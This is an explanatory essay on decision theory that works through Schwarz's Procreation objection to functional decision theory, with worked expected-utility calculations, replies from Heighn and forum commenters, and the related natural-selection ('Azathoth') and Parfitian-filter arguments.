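# Procreation arguments in decision theory: choices whose rule may have settled the chooser's own existence

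## Decision rules, policies and predicted choices

A man is deciding whether to have children and is sure they would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and used the same decision rule he uses. If the right choice under that rule were not to have children, the son would probably not exist. He values existing, even miserably, so the right choice under the rule is to have children.

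Wolfgang Schwarz presented this case, which he called Procreation, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) as an objection to functional decision theory, which was then new. The case belongs to decision theory, the study of which choices are rational for someone with given beliefs and wants. Decision theorists usually start with expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 30% chance of $100 is worth $30 to someone who cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

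Most of the quarrel is about which probabilities to use. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the paper Schwarz was attacking, write the common core of the rival theories like this:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here a is an act, x is what the agent has observed, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, each with its utility U(o). The difficult term is P(a ↪ o; x), the probability that o would occur in a hypothetical situation where the agent does a after observing x. An agent performs only one of her possible acts and has to imagine the others, and the theories differ over what she should change in her picture of the world when she imagines them.

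### Three ways to imagine acting otherwise

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes that she has done a, adds this to everything else she knows, and looks at how good the world then seems. She should choose the act that would be the best news. With V for the utility of the outcome and E for its expected value under her probabilities P, the rule is:

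EDT(P, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. One should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, and for this the agent needs a graph G of what causes what as well as her probabilities. The operator "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the act to a, recomputes everything causally downstream of it and leaves the rest alone:

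CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the theory Yudkowsky and Soares propose. They think of an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function, which takes in beliefs, wants and observations and gives out an act. Other things in the world may compute the same function, for instance a psychological twin, or a predictor with a good model of the agent. One should choose the output that would be best if the function gave it everywhere that anything computes it:

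FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The FDT(P, G, x) inside the brackets is a variable in the agent's own model of the world that stands for the output of her decision function on these inputs. The graph G must now show logical connections as well as causal ones. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that working out such a graph from observation is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Supposing that the function gives an output it does not give is also a counterpossible, meaning a supposition that could not be true.

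EDT and CDT both condition on what the agent has observed, using the term OBS = x, so they discard any possibility the observation excludes before comparing acts. FDT has no such term. Instead, the observation determines which variable the agent intervenes on. After seeing x, she asks what would follow if her function output a on input x, and the answer may include situations in which she would never have seen x.

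FDT tracks subjunctive dependence, the relation between two systems that compute the same function, so that if one's output were different, the other's would be too. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither acts on the other, and one cannot sensibly imagine the first giving a different answer while the second's stays the same. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, since painting one green would not change the color of the other.

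The standard case of correlation without control is the smoking lesion. In this imagined case, smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Simple EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT recommend smoking, because her choice does not affect whether she has the lesion and the lesion does not compute anyone's decision function. The case is a weak refutation of EDT, since an agent who notices her own craving already has the evidence and smoking adds nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem badly confused and advise philosophers to drop it. It is still a useful label for this kind of correlation, and much of the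 difficulty with Procreation is deciding whether a father is more like the lesion, which is only correlated with the agent's choice, or more like a second calculator, which computes the same function as the first.

### Two full boxes

FDT disagrees with both of the older rules on a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. In the original problem, box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in B if she predicted that the agent would take only B ("one-boxing"), and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both boxes ("two-boxing"). Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing is $990,000 and that of two-boxing is $11,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing. CDT treats the contents of B as fixed and recommends two-boxing, because it yields $1,000 more whatever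 B contains. FDT recommends one-boxing, on the ground that the agent and the predictor's model of her carry out the same computation.

In a version that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher (2006), both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills B if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave A behind. The agent walks in and sees two full boxes.

CDT conditions on the agent seeing that B is full. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so she should take both. EDT now agrees, because she can already see the million and taking only one box gives her no further evidence that it is there. FDT still recommends one box. Suppose her decision function gives "take B only" on seeing B full. With probability 0.99 the predictor foresaw this, B is full and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor erred,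 B is empty, and she does whatever she does on seeing an empty box. If q is the probability that she then takes both, for $1,000, the expected total is $990,000 + $10q. Suppose instead that the function gives "take both". With probability 0.99 B is empty and she gets $1,000 with probability q. With probability 0.01 the predictor erred and she gets $1,001,000. The expected total is $10,010 + $990q. An agent who finds B empty may as well take the $1,000, so q should be 1, which gives $990,010 for the one-box rule and $11,000 for the two-box rule.

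The second sum looks odd because it gives most of its weight to a situation the agent can see she is not in. She sees a million dollars in the box, but she evaluates two-boxing mostly by considering the case where the box is empty.

On the same assumptions, one-boxing is the better choice if the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time, far below 99%, because the prize is a thousand times the sum the agent gives up. Even a very weak dependence is enough when something valuable is at stake, and in Procreation the agent's existence is at stake.

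Philosophers have not settled whether to take one box or both. Schwarz thinks it rational to take both when both are full and regards FDT's advice as insane, but he grants that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before walking in, since she does far better when she cannot see into B, and they find it alarming that a theory of rationality would give her reason to avoid information. Their main argument is that one-boxers of the right kind nearly always find the million and two-boxers nearly never do.

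Even Newcomb's original problem remains in dispute. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that ordinary predictors, who exploit statistical patterns, give the agent no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. According to Neal, a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, and the agent could not tell whether she was the simulation. CDT would then recommend taking one box, since her choice might cause the predictor to fill B. This argument does not apply to Procreation, because the father did not simulate his son and nothing the son does now could cause his father to do anything.

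### Judging acts and judging policies

One can also describe the choice between the transparent boxes as a choice among policies. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face. With two things she might see and two things she might do, there are four of them, and a 99% predictor gives them these values before anyone has looked in the boxes:

| If B is full | If B is empty | Expected value |
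|---|---|---|
| take B only | take both | $990,010 |
| take B only | take B only | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take B only | $10,010 |

Nobody disputes the table. A CDT agent who knew in advance what was coming and could bind herself before the prediction would bind herself to the first row. The dispute is about an agent who has made no such commitment and now faces the full boxes. Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that a person who has bound herself to one-box carries out a plan, like an automaton, rather than making a decision when the time comes. On his view, it can be rational to make oneself into such an automaton without it being rational to *decide* on one box. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if committing was rational, then so is acting as though one had committed, which also saves the trouble of arranging the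 commitment.

A rule that takes their side in full generality is called updateless: it ranks whole policies by prior probabilities (those the agent starts from before taking an observation into account) and does not first rule out possibilities that observation has excluded. The idea goes back to Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which described a decision algorithm that never sets the probability of an excluded possibility to zero. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the later form of the procedure. Before any input arrives, the algorithm scores every mapping f from inputs to outputs:

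EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Each E is a way the world might run, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The algorithm selects the best mapping, f*, and returns f*(X) when it receives an input X. An updateless agent therefore still uses her observations, because they tell her which part of the policy to carry out. Dai shows that in an ordinary case, such as predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn, the best policy is the one a normal learner would follow, which is to estimate the chance of red from the remaining balls after each draw.

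The two ways of choosing give different answers in what Dai's post calls counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads. An agent who starts with $100 can expect $5,050 on average with a policy of paying and $100 with a policy of refusing, so an updateless agent pays, even though she knows that the coin landed heads and that she will get nothing in return. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT agents refuse once the coin has landed, although they would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

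*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a less fanciful game with the same structure. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chances, and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If Bob can reason about her well, Alice does better on average by hiding low cards, even though showing a low card loses her nothing and hiding it loses her 25 cents. This is because, if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Her average loss is therefore 50 cents if she shows low cards and 25 cents if she hides them.

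FDT's formula is updateless only in that it does not condition on OBS = x. It still compares single acts on a single input, so it has to take as given what the agent would do on other inputs (represented by q above). Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses among policies, and that as far as they can tell the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. For Procreation, the important feature is that the formula does not condition on OBS = x. One's own existence is also something one has observed, and there is no obvious reason for a rule that does not condition on observations to make an exception for this one.

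### A case where survival depends on the rule

Parfit's Hitchhiker is the standard problem closest to the procreation cases. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The problem is whether the agent should pay once she is safe in the city.

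A CDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent agrees, since she already knows that she has been saved and paying would only be news that she is $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them there. An FDT agent pays, and almost always gets the ride. If the driver errs equally often in both directions, the disposition to pay has an expected cost of $10,990 and the disposition to refuse has one of $990,000. The gap of $979,010 is the same as the gap between one-boxing and two-boxing when the boxes are transparent, and Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the two problems are the same. They wonder why many people would pay the driver but also take both boxes. Perhaps the money is more vivid in the box problem and the desert is more vivid in the hitchhiker problem, or perhaps cheating a rescuer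 feels wrong in a way that outwitting a predictor does not. If people would pay partly out of gratitude, the hitchhiker problem is weaker evidence for FDT than it first appears.

The hitchhiker's survival depends on her rule, but she was born whatever her rule is, so she can hope for the ride and regret being a person who would not pay. Demski and Garrabrant describe updateless choice as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to, which is easy to follow in her case because she has an earlier self. The man in Procreation did not yet exist when his father was deciding whether to procreate, so he could not have committed to anything then. An updateless rule would judge his policy from a prior that he never held.

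## The Procreation argument step by step

Schwarz encountered functional decision theory when a philosophy journal asked him to referee Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He recommended letting them resubmit it after major revisions, but the editors had already been through one round of revisions and rejected it. Schwarz does not normally publish his reports, but Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia, and he wanted to explain why academic philosophers had not taken up their theory and why he thought it was wrong. His case against the theory includes Procreation, which is not among the complaints he reprinted from the report.

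Just before he introduces the case, Schwarz concedes that following FDT can have real benefits. If people know that a man follows FDT and therefore never pays blackmailers, they are less likely to blackmail him, although the rule would serve him badly if someone did so anyway. An engineer designing an agent to do well over its whole life would take such benefits into account, and Schwarz thinks it makes sense to count them, at least as long as they come from the agent's own dispositions. An FDT agent considers more than the effects of its own dispositions. It supposes that FDT recommends an act to everyone who follows it, then weighs everything that would be different as a result, including what other people would have done.

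In most standard cases, we can't tell these two ways of counting apart. A blackmailer reacts to what he thinks his victim is like, and Newcomb's predictor to what she thinks the player is like. The father in Procreation did not react to anything about his son, who had no dispositions yet. If the son's choice bears on the father's at all, it is only because both apply the same theory.

Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares did not have the man make a more modest supposition, that he is the kind of agent who has children in this situation. This might be true or false, so it is not a counterpossible. With this supposition, the Procreation argument would fail, because the father would have made the same decision whatever kind of agent his son turned out to be. So the case is a problem for FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, but perhaps not for other theories that judge an agent by his dispositions.

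### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The man's father once faced the same choice that the man faces now.
2. His father probably made that choice by following FDT.
3. If FDT recommended against having children in this choice, there is a significant probability that the man would not exist.
4. The man would rather exist and be miserable than not exist.

Therefore, FDT recommends that he have children.

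The argument needs both of the first two premises, because what FDT recommends depends on the problem. A father who followed FDT but loved children would have faced a different problem from his son's, so FDT could have recommended having children to him but not to his son. A father who dreaded children but followed CDT would have faced the same problem as his son but used a different theory to decide. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, a defence of FDT on the forum LessWrong, Heighn considers a man whose father followed CDT. FDT recommends that this man stay childless, because its recommendation had no influence on his father.

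Premise 3 introduces the counterpossible. The man imagines that FDT gives a different answer to this problem, so he has to imagine that answer everywhere someone put the problem to FDT, not only in his own case. In an earlier post, *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, and the discussion below it, Heighn describes the man's decision procedure as running at least once and possibly twice. It runs first in his father, and runs again in the man only if the father's output is "have children". When the man asks what would follow from "no children", the earliest thing that changes is his father's decision, and the man would then probably not exist to make his own.

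The conclusion does not quite follow from these premises. Under premise 4, the man prefers a miserable existence to no existence, but there is a third possible outcome, existing without children, which he likes best. If FDT recommended against children, he might still have been born, say because his father did not follow FDT, and he would then be happy. Whether FDT recommends children depends on how probable this is and how much better a happy life is than a miserable one, and Schwarz gives no numbers for either.

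### Putting numbers on the case

Heighn supplies some. A life without children is worth 1,000,000 to the man, a life with children is worth 100,000, and never existing adds nothing to the total, so it counts as 0. (Whether never existing can have a value for anyone is a question of its own.) Heighn sets the probability that the father's choice matches FDT's output at 0.99. The man then compares two totals:

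Have children: 0.99 × 100,000 = 99,000

No children: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

FDT recommends having children by a wide margin. The 1% stands for two different errors. If FDT outputs "have children", there is a 1% chance that the father had none anyway and the man was never born. If it outputs "no children", there is a 1% chance that the father had a child anyway, which is the only case in which the man gets the happy life worth 1,000,000.

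Writing p for the probability of a match, FDT recommends children when

p × 100,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000

which holds when p is above 10/11, or about 0.909. At 90% the totals are 90,000 for having children and 100,000 for not having them, and FDT recommends against.

Heighn's way of handling errors suits a predictor better than a father. A predictor who is right 99% of the time can be wrong in either direction. But if the father did not follow FDT, there is no reason to think he did the opposite of what it recommends. He may simply have had children, as most men do. Suppose, then, that the father followed FDT with probability d, and otherwise would have had children regardless. If FDT's output is "have children", the man certainly exists, and the output is worth 100,000. If the output is "no children", he exists only if his father did not follow FDT, so it is worth (1 − d) × 1,000,000. The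 two are equal at d = 0.9, and FDT recommends having children only when d is higher than that.

| Strength of the dependence | No children | Children, if the father can err both ways | Children, if a father without FDT had them anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| 95% | 50,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| 90.9% (10/11) | 90,909 | 90,909 | 100,000 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
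| 50% | 500,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

The two thresholds are close together, and both are surprisingly high. With the transparent boxes, a predictor barely better than chance was enough, because the agent gives up $1,000 to protect $1,000,000. On Heighn's values, the man gives up 900,000 to protect 100,000, because having children would protect his existence but destroy nine tenths of its value. Schwarz's description specifies only "a significant probability" of not existing, but the probability would have to be overwhelming to justify having children.

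Heighn's values may make the argument look weaker than it is, though. Schwarz's man *highly* values existing, even miserably, which suggests that most of the value lies in existing at all. Suppose a childless life is worth 10,000,000 and children reduce that by the same 900,000 as before, to 9,100,000. The threshold then falls to about 52% if the father can err both ways. If a father who did not follow FDT would have had children anyway, FDT recommends children whenever the chance that the father followed FDT is above 9%.

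In general, let H be the value of a happy childless life and M the value of a miserable one with children, with never existing at 0. FDT recommends children when

p > H / (H + M), if the father can err both ways

d > 1 − M / H, if a father who did not follow FDT had children anyway

As M falls towards 0, both thresholds rise towards certainty. If M is below 0, meaning the man would rather never have lived than live with children, no degree of dependence is enough.

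### Why CDT and EDT recommend against children

If the son is a CDT agent, his father's decision is over and nothing he does now can cause it to have gone differently. He compares 100,000 for having children with 1,000,000 for not having them, and stays childless. This result does not depend on CDT treating his existence as something he has observed. If he were unsure whether he had been born and gave it a probability of q, having children would be worth q × 100,000 and not having them q × 1,000,000. His choice does not affect q, so he would still stay childless.

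EDT recommends that the man have no children, so it differs from FDT here, although the two theories give the same recommendation in Newcomb's original problem. If fathers and sons tend to decide alike, a decision against children would be evidence that his father decided against them too, if he did not already know that his father had a child. His decision might still tell him something else about his father, for instance that the two of them did not follow the same theory, but he cares only about existing and being happy. Given that he exists, he expects to be happier without children.

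EDT recommends taking both boxes for the same reason when the boxes are transparent, but its verdict in Procreation is even more secure. A player who forgot what she had seen in the boxes would go back to taking one. Forgetting would not change the man's choice in this way, because only someone who exists can decide against having children, so supposing that he decides against them includes supposing that he was born. To get FDT's answer from evidential reasoning, he would have to judge policies instead of acts. Without knowing whether he was born, he would ask how good it would be to learn that he *would* refuse children if he were.

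Procreation therefore fits MacAskill's general objection, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, that FDT sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another. This violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option would bring about should take the best one. The man is sure that he exists and what children would do to his life, so CDT and EDT follow the principle here and FDT does not. The blogger omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, makes the same objection about existence in particular, arguing that once a person exists, there is no chance that he doesn't, whatever he does.

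A childless CDT agent has a life worth 1,000,000 and an FDT agent with children has one worth 100,000. Schwarz concludes from this that FDT agents fare much worse in the case. Heighn agrees and puts the gap at $990,000, although the values in Heighn's post give a gap of $900,000 between two people who both exist. But Heighn calls the comparison unfair, because only the FDT agent has a father who shares his theory, and proposes a variant called Procreation* in which every agent has such a father.

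### What the man's existence tells him about his father

Schwarz adds in brackets that the man knows his father decided to have children. If FDT recommends having children in this situation, the father did what a follower of FDT would have done, which "incrementally" confirms that he was one. That is, it raises the probability that he followed FDT, possibly by very little. This supports premise 2, which is otherwise rather hard to believe because few fathers have heard of FDT.

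An example shows how the confirmation works. Before the man takes his own birth into account, he thinks it equally likely that his father did or did not follow FDT in this choice. If the father followed FDT, he certainly had children. If he did not, there was a one-half chance that he had them. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that he followed FDT, given that he had a child, is:

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

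The birth has raised the probability that the father follows FDT from 1/2 to 2/3. The increase depends on how common children are among fathers who do not follow FDT. If 90% of these men have children, the probability rises only to about 53%, and if they all do, it does not rise.

The man's birth also confirms, to the same degree, every other hypothesis on which his father was sure to have children. Suppose the probability that his father followed FDT is 1/2, and that half of the fathers who don't follow FDT love children and always have them, while the other half never have any. The man's birth then raises the probability that his father loved children from 1/4 to 1/3, the same proportional increase as the rise from 1/2 to 2/3 for FDT. A father who loved children did not face his son's choice, so premise 1 is false on this hypothesis. The man's birth is therefore evidence that his father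 followed FDT, but it doesn't help him tell whether his father was a reluctant follower of FDT or a man who was happy to have a family.

It also depends on FDT's verdict, which depends on the probability the man starts with. Suppose he starts at 1/2, as in the example, and has Heighn's values. If FDT's output is "have children", he exists with probability 3/4, which is worth 75,000. If it is "no children", he exists with probability 1/4, which is worth 250,000. He has to use 1/2 rather than 2/3 because FDT's formula does not condition on his having been born. FDT therefore recommends against children. A father who followed FDT would have had none, so the man can conclude from his own existence that his father did not follow it in this choice. His birth, which earlier confirmed premise 2, therefore refutes it here.

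Schwarz's example works as he describes only if a life with children is worth more than a third of a life without them. If it is worth 400,000, the totals are 300,000 for having children and 250,000 for not having them, so FDT recommends children, and the probability that the man's father followed FDT rises to 2/3. With Heighn's values, the man would have to start out more than 9/11 (about 82%) sure that his father followed FDT. His birth can strengthen that belief only if it is already strong enough for FDT to recommend children.

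### Why did the first ancestor have children?

In January 2019, a commenter called artifax asked under Schwarz's post why the father had children if they made him miserable. The commenter started from a version in which the dependence is perfect, meaning that the father had children if and only if the son will.

In that version the man can prove that he will have children, since he exists. Artifax then derives a contradiction. If the man has no children, he does not exist, so he ought to have them. But he knows that he exists, so it is also true that if he has no children, he exists and is happy, so he ought not to have them. Artifax concludes that no such world is possible.

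The second half of the proof moves too fast, because it treats "if he has no children, he exists" as true merely because he exists. On this reading of "if", anyone who is certain what she will do can prove absurd things about her alternatives. A woman who is certain that she will pick up a $100 note rather than a $1 note can prove that if she picks up the $1 note, she will be Queen of France, since such a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. The problem is how she reasons about what she will not do, not her situation, and both she and the man need a better way of reasoning. Schwarz raises a similar worry against FDT. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If an FDT agent reasoned this way about FDT giving a different output, she could derive anything.

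Artifax's other argument is better. The father presumably reasoned as his son does. He had children because, if FDT had recommended against them, his own father would have had none. The grandfather reasoned the same way about the great-grandfather, and so on back. But the line must have started with a man whose existence did not depend on what FDT recommends. Children would have made this man miserable and he had nothing to gain from them, so FDT recommended against them and he had none. The man in Schwarz's story would be his descendant, and so does not exist. Artifax infers that no FDT agent can face the problem.

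Schwarz replied two days later that he had not meant any of his cases to be deterministic, so an FDT agent could face one of them. This removes the contradiction. The first man in the line may have had a child by accident, or may not have followed FDT. But the reply does not yet explain how a later father could have had the same reasons as his son. An accident can explain one birth, but that child exists because of the accident, not because of FDT.

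A commenter named James made roughly this point in October 2022. He argued that Schwarz shows why the son would have children but gives no matching reason for the father, whose own existence did not depend on the choice in the same way. According to James, FDT would have recommended that the father stay childless. Since the father had a child, his choice must have been different in some way, and that difference breaks the connection between the two decisions. Schwarz replied that he had never said the father faced the same choice, only that the son has *reason to believe* his father did. He added that CDT and EDT have no trouble with someone in the son's position, and that he was willing to be corrected about FDT if somebody would apply it properly.

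James is right about a family in which everyone knows the history. The first man knows that his existence does not depend on FDT, so he stays childless if he follows FDT. Suppose he has a son by accident. The son knows that his father faced a different choice, with nothing to weigh against the misery, so changing FDT's answer to the son's problem does not change what the father did. FDT therefore recommends that the son stay childless too. The same reasoning applies to the grandson, if another accident produces one, and to every later descendant.

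Schwarz's answer works if the men do not know the history. Imagine a line of twenty men who all have the same evidence that their fathers dreaded children and followed FDT. The evidence is misleading only for the first man, whose father liked children and did not follow FDT. None of them knows his place in the line, and each is 95% confident that his father was like himself. If each also has Heighn's values, and assumes that a father unlike him would have had children anyway, then having children is worth 100,000 to him and staying childless is worth 50,000. FDT therefore recommends having children to all twenty, and the example does not require an infinite line of ancestors.

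The regress therefore shows that the case depends on the man's ignorance, not that Procreation is impossible. If he learned that he was the first in the line, FDT would recommend that he stay childless. It is also unclear where he should get his 95% from. Nineteen of the twenty men have fathers like themselves only because the line is twenty men long, and it is that long only because FDT recommended children to every one of them.

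## Whether a parent's choice depends on one's own

Schwarz stipulates that the man in his example has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. Few real people could say the same of their fathers. Seven years earlier, a writer on LessWrong had tried to reach a similar conclusion from the fact that every living person's ancestors all reproduced.

### The Azathoth argument

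The argument comes from the 2011 post *You're in Newcomb's Box*. The post opens with a story about a god who creates only the people he expects to take one box, then replaces the god with natural selection, which it calls Azathoth.

The author starts with ordinary explanations by purpose. A knife has a handle so that people can hold it without cutting themselves. Taken literally, this explains an earlier event (someone made a handle) by a later one (someone holds it). The longer explanation is that knife-makers settled on designs that tended to be useful. According to the author, a one-boxer reasons backwards in the same way when she says that box B contains a million dollars because she is not going to take box A. She could then also say that she exists because she is going to have lots of children. Selection favours those who leave descendants, so if she leaves none, it is less likely that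 selection would have produced her.

It would follow that anyone who takes one box should also try to leave more descendants, until the sacrifice outweighs a slightly better chance of having existed. The author finds this repugnant, because cheating, rape and murder can all be ways to leave descendants, and ends by asking readers to refute the essay rather than live by it.

Unlike Procreation, the Azathoth argument does not assume that anyone's father followed a particular decision theory. It also demands more, because it sets no limit on how many children one should have.

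### Copying without predicting

Many replies under the post point out that natural selection, unlike Newcomb's predictor, does not predict what anyone will do. Genes that helped their carriers reproduce became more common, and a person alive today is a product of that history whatever she goes on to do. One commenter noted that plenty of people exist despite making no effort to maximise their descendants. These exceptions show that any connection between choosing and existing is loose, but they don't rule one out, just as some two-boxers find a million dollars when the predictor is right only 99% of the time.

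The author expected the objection that nobody can bargain with a mindless process, and answered that a law of physics could fill the boxes in place of a predictor without changing what the player should do. That seems right, since calculators have no minds either, and FDT lets one calculator's output depend on another's. But the contents of the boxes would still depend on the player's choice under such a law, whereas selection depended only on what her ancestors did.

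In the comments on *You're in Newcomb's Box*, its author offered a better defence. Suppose that instead of making a forecast, the predictor finds the past player who most reminds him of the present one, and fills box B if and only if that person took one box. The author thinks the present player should still take one box, as long as the prize is large enough to make up for the looser connection. Another commenter calculated that if the two players choose alike 95% of the time, one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing about $51,000, the same as with a predictor who is right 95% of the time.

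The past player is a good model for a father, who may have resembled his son but made no forecast about him. However, the commenter's calculation uses ordinary conditional probabilities, as EDT does. The 95% measures how often the two players agree, regardless of why. FDT counts this agreement only if it comes from the players working through the same problem in the same way, in which case it recommends one box. If they agree because both grew up in a town where everyone takes one box, FDT recommends two. So the defence works only if similar people choose alike because they reason in the same way.

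The author mentions couples who were justifiably confident that their child would turn out a certain way and would not have had the child otherwise. But before conception, parents know nothing about this child in particular. They can rely only on what they know about themselves, their families and people in general, so they would have made the same forecast about any child of theirs. Their forecast therefore depends very little on how the child actually decides things.

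One commenter who rejected the Azathoth argument conceded that a person might be in a Newcomb-like situation with her parents if they had made a similar decision when they chose to have her. Schwarz published a similar case in 2018.

### Genes and the smoking lesion

Another commenter argued that the Azathoth argument has the structure of the smoking lesion and not that of Newcomb's problem:

| Smoking lesion | Azathoth argument |
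|---|---|
| Smoking | Acting well, against one's evolved drives |
| Having the lesion | Carrying genes that incline one to act well |
| Getting cancer | Having had a smaller chance of being born |

If this is right, Azathoth poses no problem for a theory that recommends both smoking and one-boxing, as FDT does, because acting well is at most unfavorable evidence about one's genes and doesn't change them.

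One commenter replied that the lesion produces only an urge, and that once the agent has noticed it, she can choose freely, knowing that her choice cannot affect whether she has the lesion. In Newcomb's problem, the money correlates with the agent's final decision. The commenter thought reproduction was more like Newcomb's problem, because a gene is passed on only if its carrier reproduces. A critic answered that the agent's decision determines whether she passes on her genes, but not whether she inherited them.

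A defender of the Azathoth argument then gave its most careful version. Suppose a woman carries a gene, G, that affects how people decide whether to have children. If G makes people decide against having children, her ancestors who carried it had none, and she does not exist. If choosing means fixing the output of whatever produces the choice, then by deciding against children she makes G a gene for deciding against them, in her ancestors as well as in herself.

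She and her ancestors do share G, but G is not a decision procedure. It is one of thousands of genes that, together with upbringing, shape a brain, and it might incline one carrier towards having many children and another towards having none. We can therefore infer little from her decision about what G did in her great-grandmother. One critic denied the conditional, arguing that even if G does make people decide against having children, her ancestors who carried it had them, since she exists.

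Someone else pointed out that genes seem to act on cruder things than reproductive decisions, such as the desire for sex and status. For most of human history, these desires led to children whether or not anyone had decided to have them. In a person who follows the same desires today but uses contraception, the genes may be doing just what they did in her ancestors. Another commenter thought this was a good solution if genes are too blunt to affect things like condom use, but still wondered about an alien species whose genes fixed its behaviour in much more detail. In that species, a gene would be close to a decision function, and the Azathoth argument would have some force.

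### Reasons the ancestors never had

Someone who has a large family because she read the Azathoth argument is not doing what her ancestors did, because none of them had read it. Several commenters on *You're in Newcomb's Box* made versions of this objection. One compared her to an inventor who thinks of a product and tries to buy it, but finds that nobody sells it because she is the first to think of it. Another argued that anyone who overrides her instincts to follow a decision theory has broken the connection between her genes and her choice, unless she inherited a tendency to adopt that theory.

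A further comment treats this sort of control over the past as a matter of what the agent doesn't yet know. Someone deciding how to vote learns something from her decision about how similar people will vote, but the more she already knows about them independently, the less her decision adds. She may have a little influence of this kind if she acts on simple considerations that also occurred to her ancestors, but none if her considerations are elaborate and new. The commenter expected the influence to be small in practice because human minds are complicated.

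This objection is stronger against Procreation than against Azathoth. The son's only reason for having children is that his father's choice depended on the rule the son is now applying. If his father never thought about such a rule, the two men had different reasons, and the father's decision did not come from the reasoning the son is using. Nobody who is an adult in 2026 has a parent who had read either the Azathoth post or Schwarz's before conceiving them.

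A defender can say that the father did not need to read anything. People have probably long asked "where would you be if your parents had thought like that?", which is the same argument in everyday words. The author argues similarly, in a move the post calls adding abstraction, that one's ancestors could also have reasoned themselves out of having children, and that ideas hostile to reproduction have existed throughout history.

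Describing the decision more abstractly weakens the dependence. If we describe a father and son as each deciding whether to have children, all things considered, then nearly every father who thought about it faced the same decision as his son. But people who fit that description decide both ways, so one man's answer doesn't settle another's. If we describe the son's reasoning in enough detail to settle the answer, hardly any father fits the description.

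The comments include a case in which the Azathoth argument probably would work. On an imaginary planet, conditions have stayed almost the same for a vast number of generations. Every few generations the environment resets and only spores survive, so nobody can leave messages or build up technology. Anyone who thought of the argument there could assume that many of her ancestors had thought of it too. Another commenter asked whether the argument might eventually work on Earth if enough people learned of it. The reply was that it probably wouldn't, because at the outset nobody has ancestors who used the argument, so nobody has a reason to start. But if several generations adopted it by mistake, their descendants might have a good reason to follow it, much like the later men in a line whose first member had misleading evidence about his father.

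### Parental care as a filter

SilasBarta's *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* uses a version of Parfit's Hitchhiker to explain why parents make great sacrifices to look after their children. In this version, a driver who predicts perfectly rescues only those hitchhikers who will later pay one cent. Everyone who wakes up safe is therefore someone who pays, even though paying can no longer bring any benefit. SilasBarta calls such a situation a Parfitian filter. In the case of parents, natural selection plays the part of the driver, and the hitchhiker is a kind of mind passed down the generations. Minds without a strong enough tendency to care for their children died out, so anyone now in a position to decide whether to care for a child probably has that tendency.

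There are then two ways to explain a devoted mother. She may value her child's welfare as well as her own, or she may value only her own but use a decision rule that survived selection and therefore leads her to look after the child. SilasBarta grants that the two explanations predict the same behaviour and prefers the second because it makes fewer assumptions. Both assume that the mother's rule survived selection, but the first also assumes that she values someone else.

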